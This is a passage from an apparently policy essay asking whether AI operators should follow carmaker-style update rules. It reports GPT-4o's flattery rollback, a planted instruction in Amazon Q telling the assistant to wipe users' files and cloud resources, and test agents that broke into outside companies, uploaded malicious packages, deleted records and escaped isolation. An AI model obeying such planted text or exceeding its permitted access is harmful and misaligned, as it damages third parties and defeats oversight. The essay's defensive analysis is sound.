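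The small user test was a kind of staged rollout. It gave the wrong answer because OpenAI was measuring whether users approved, and people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI could collect data quickly. If 1% of ChatGPT's users got a new version and each had one conversation a week, it would have 300,000 conversations in about ten hours, whereas a trial with 50 delivery robots needs 300 days to show fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. But a larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer.

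By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night, which reduced the harm, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. As with the faulty Jeep update, R156's restoration rule would not have helped, because nothing went wrong during installation.

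OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also plans an extra test phase for volunteers in some cases.

### A planted instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant. Programmers install an extension, a small program that adds the assistant to their code editor and sends their requests to a model in Amazon's cloud. In this case users do receive a file, the extension, and it contained text from an attacker.

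AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an access token in the extension's build system. The token had more permissions than it needed, and an outsider used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The build system then automatically included that code in official version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives the release date as 17 July 2025.

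The planted text told the assistant, in plain language, to delete the user's files and cloud resources as part of a "cleaning" job, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud company, found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that figure doesn't show how many had this version. The attacker reportedly meant it as a warning about Amazon's security, but someone who intended damage and wrote working code could have used the same token.

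A signature check would not have stopped this release, because Amazon itself published it. A second person comparing the new version with the old one might well have noticed an instruction to delete everything. R156 requires carmakers to document the purpose and effects of each update, but that record helps little if the build system includes whatever is in the code repository.

AWS cancelled the token, withdrew the bad version and released a clean one. It also published the bad version's hash, which lets companies search their computers for copies. The public learned of the problem on 23 July, almost a week after the bad version was released, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*.

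### The car duties, one by one

The table sets the main duties from R155 and R156 beside what operators do.

| Duty for cars | Nearest equivalent | Practice at named developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests before every change, including changes to the prompt | OpenAI uses test sets, expert trials and small user tests | The operator chooses the tests and pass marks |
| Authorised change | Servers refuse weights or prompts without the required approvals | xAI promised to stop unreviewed edits. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights | No authority has to certify the process |
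| Version identity | One identifier for everything that shapes an answer | xAI publishes prompts. AWS published the hash of a bad release | Users can't link an answer to an exact configuration |
| Notice | A description of each change in advance | OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates | Users often can't refuse or postpone a change |
| Restoration | The previous version stays ready to take over | OpenAI went back to the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours | Users can't do it themselves |
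| Monitoring | Continual checks on answers and actions | xAI announced a round-the-clock team. Anthropic blocks some dangerous actions live | Monitors miss what nobody thought to measure |
| Reporting | Prompt reports to an authority and to those affected | xAI made a public statement after two days, AWS after six | Much depends on the operator's goodwill |

Identifying the version in use needs the most work. OpenAI has long let business customers request a dated version of a model, but the date mainly identifies the weights. The model's answers also depend on the system prompt, the filters that block some requests, the tools the model may use and the server settings.

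An identifier modelled on the RXSWIN would cover all of these. The operator would hash each part, list the hashes in a manifest and send a hash of the manifest with every answer for the robot to log. If a robot gave a visitor dangerous advice, an investigator could check the log to see whether the configuration had changed that morning and ask the operator to reproduce it.

The hospital would still have to trust the operator, whose own servers compute the hash. Attestation could reduce that dependence, because protected hardware in the data centre would sign a record of the software it had loaded. Apple's phones already send certain AI requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log.

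Notice is more useful if the customer can act on it. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If the operator of the voice model gave two weeks' notice and kept both versions running, the hospital could ask each version 200 typical visitor questions and check whether any answers had become worse. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

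Restoring an earlier version of a model is easier than restoring a car's software, since there is no battery to drain and no controller that may fail to restart. The operator only needs enough servers that can run the old version. But restoring it does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as deleting a programmer's files, and may not remove everything that version stored. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made its flattery worse in some cases. If the restored version reads notes that the faulty one wrote, part of the fault can persist. The operator should therefore record which version wrote each note, so that it can delete the bad ones.

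### When the model reaches other people's computers

The car rules are mainly about keeping attackers out. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself, can also break into someone else's systems, so its outgoing connections need protection too.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had done this in four incidents during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The test environment, built by an outside partner, should have been closed, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

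In one test, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and Claude extracted its credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. The fourth incident also involved break-ins at outside organisations.

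Anthropic was slow to discover the incidents. It found the first three on 24 July 2026, although the earliest dated from April, and it began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. The fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. Under a monitoring duty like R155's, an auditor could have asked who was reading the test logs, though the duty would not have guaranteed faster discovery.

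A firewall can limit outgoing connections to a list of permitted destinations, much as the delivery robot's gateway limits incoming commands. The firewall must run outside the environment the agent controls, because otherwise the agent could edit the list.

Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Under the new default described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments for security tests with reduced safeguards may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default.

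The verification may matter most, since the testers had wrongly believed that the environments were closed. A short program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the test can start only if the attempt fails. At one second per run, this check would add about 39 hours of computing time across the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review.

A firewall can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Even a sound firewall has to let some traffic through. A coding agent may need to download packages from PyPI, which also accepts uploads, so the firewall has to distinguish downloads from uploads.

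The Amazon Q instruction would probably have passed such a filter, because it told the assistant to delete the user's own cloud resources over connections that programmers need for their daily work. Narrower permissions would have protected users better, for example by letting the assistant read storage but requiring it to ask before deleting anything.

Some jobs allow tighter limits than others. The robots' voice model only needs to contact the robots, so its operator can block everything else. An agent that books travel has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance. Its operator could let it read freely but require a person's approval before it logs in somewhere new, uploads a file or spends money.

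### Which law applies?

The CRA covers a model in a data centre only as part of a product that needs it. An installed app is a product, but a service available only through a browser usually isn't, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The law can therefore cover a model when it is used through the operator's phone app but not when it is used through an ordinary website.

The duties would probably cover Amazon's extension, because it runs on the programmer's computer. If the same thing happened now, Amazon would probably have to report it as a severe incident.

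The CRA might not fully cover the robots' voice function. A language service that the robot maker built itself is part of the robot, but the CRA's recitals exclude a rented model that another company designed and runs as a cloud service. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) says makers must still assess rented storage as a dependency. The same reasoning should apply to a rented model, though the maker may be unable to inspect it or prevent changes to it.

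Advisers also disagree about whether the CRA covers the systems behind an update. The law firm Orrick (2026) reads the Commission's July guidance as excluding a maker's build systems and the servers that distribute security updates, but the security firm SCHUTZWERK counts a maker's own update service as part of the product. For build systems, the recitals support Orrick's reading, since they say the CRA doesn't require a maker to manage the risks to its whole network. If that reading is right, the CRA would apply to Amazon's tampered extension but not directly to the build system through which the attacker got in.

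The EU's NIS2 law requires medium-sized and large companies that provide cloud services to manage risks to their networks and report serious incidents. It doesn't entitle customers to a version identifier or to the previous model.

The AI Act adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks. The duty to protect the model clearly covers theft of the weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a system prompt, which belongs to the service built around the model. These duties began in August 2025, after the three incidents at xAI, OpenAI and Amazon.

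The first test of these duties may come from the agents' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

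The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the Act would not apply during the test phase, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Courts have not yet settled either reading.

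### Should operators have duties like carmakers?

The first argument for applying the duties to these models is that one update can affect far more people. A carmaker must have an audited process before it updates 200,000 cars, whereas OpenAI changed a chatbot with 500 million weekly users in two days under rules it had written itself. Many of the duties would also be easier for an operator to meet, because it can restore one central service, while a carmaker has to deal with thousands of cars that may be offline or low on battery.

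An outside auditor could also have found some of the weaknesses beforehand. Auditors ordinarily ask whether one person can change the prompt, as was possible at xAI, and whether the build system's token has more rights than it needs, as it did at Amazon. An audit would have been less likely to help in the GPT-4o case, because the auditor would have had to think of checking for flattery before OpenAI did.

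Operators can object that they release changes too quickly for rules like these. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and prompts can change far more often. If each change needed months of re-validation, as changes to brakes do, operators could not keep up that pace or make quick repairs such as OpenAI's prompt edit on the Sunday night, which helped users within hours.

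This is a good argument against having an authority approve each change, but R156 doesn't require that for cars either. A second person can approve a prompt edit in minutes, even on a Sunday night, and the fuller assessment can follow on Monday.

A more serious difficulty is that a general-purpose model is not a fixed product. Type approval checks measurable characteristics of a car, such as its stopping distance. A general-purpose model may act as a tutor in one conversation and a programmer in the next, and there is no agreed measure for traits such as flattery. An authority would not know what to approve, and a new prompt could change the model's behaviour after it had passed.

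Product law can accommodate software that keeps changing, at least for security. The CRA requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) also allows the maker to stop fixing older versions of a program once users can move to the latest one without extra cost. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance takes the same approach.

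The technology industry would rather keep cloud services out of product law altogether. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) complained that the CRA's recitals seem to exclude such services while other passages could be read as including them. That is a fair complaint, and a company that must already report under NIS2 shouldn't have to report the same break-in twice. But NIS2 covers the security of the operator's network, and a hospital also needs to know which model answered its visitors and when that model will change.

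The process duties therefore suit AI models in data centres well, but type approval mostly doesn't. Lawmakers could require operators whose models reach very many people or can act on other systems to control changes, record every configuration, keep a tested way to reverse changes and report incidents promptly. A small company whose chatbot recommends recipes doesn't need to be audited on these duties.

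Type approval can still work for a model in a data centre if the model has one physical job. If the robot maker moved the navigation network to its back end, the network would still have a fixed purpose, and engineers could still measure its failures, for example in collisions per kilometre. The robot would weigh the same and share the corridor with as many people, so the maker should have to test and freeze each version just as if the network ran on the robot.
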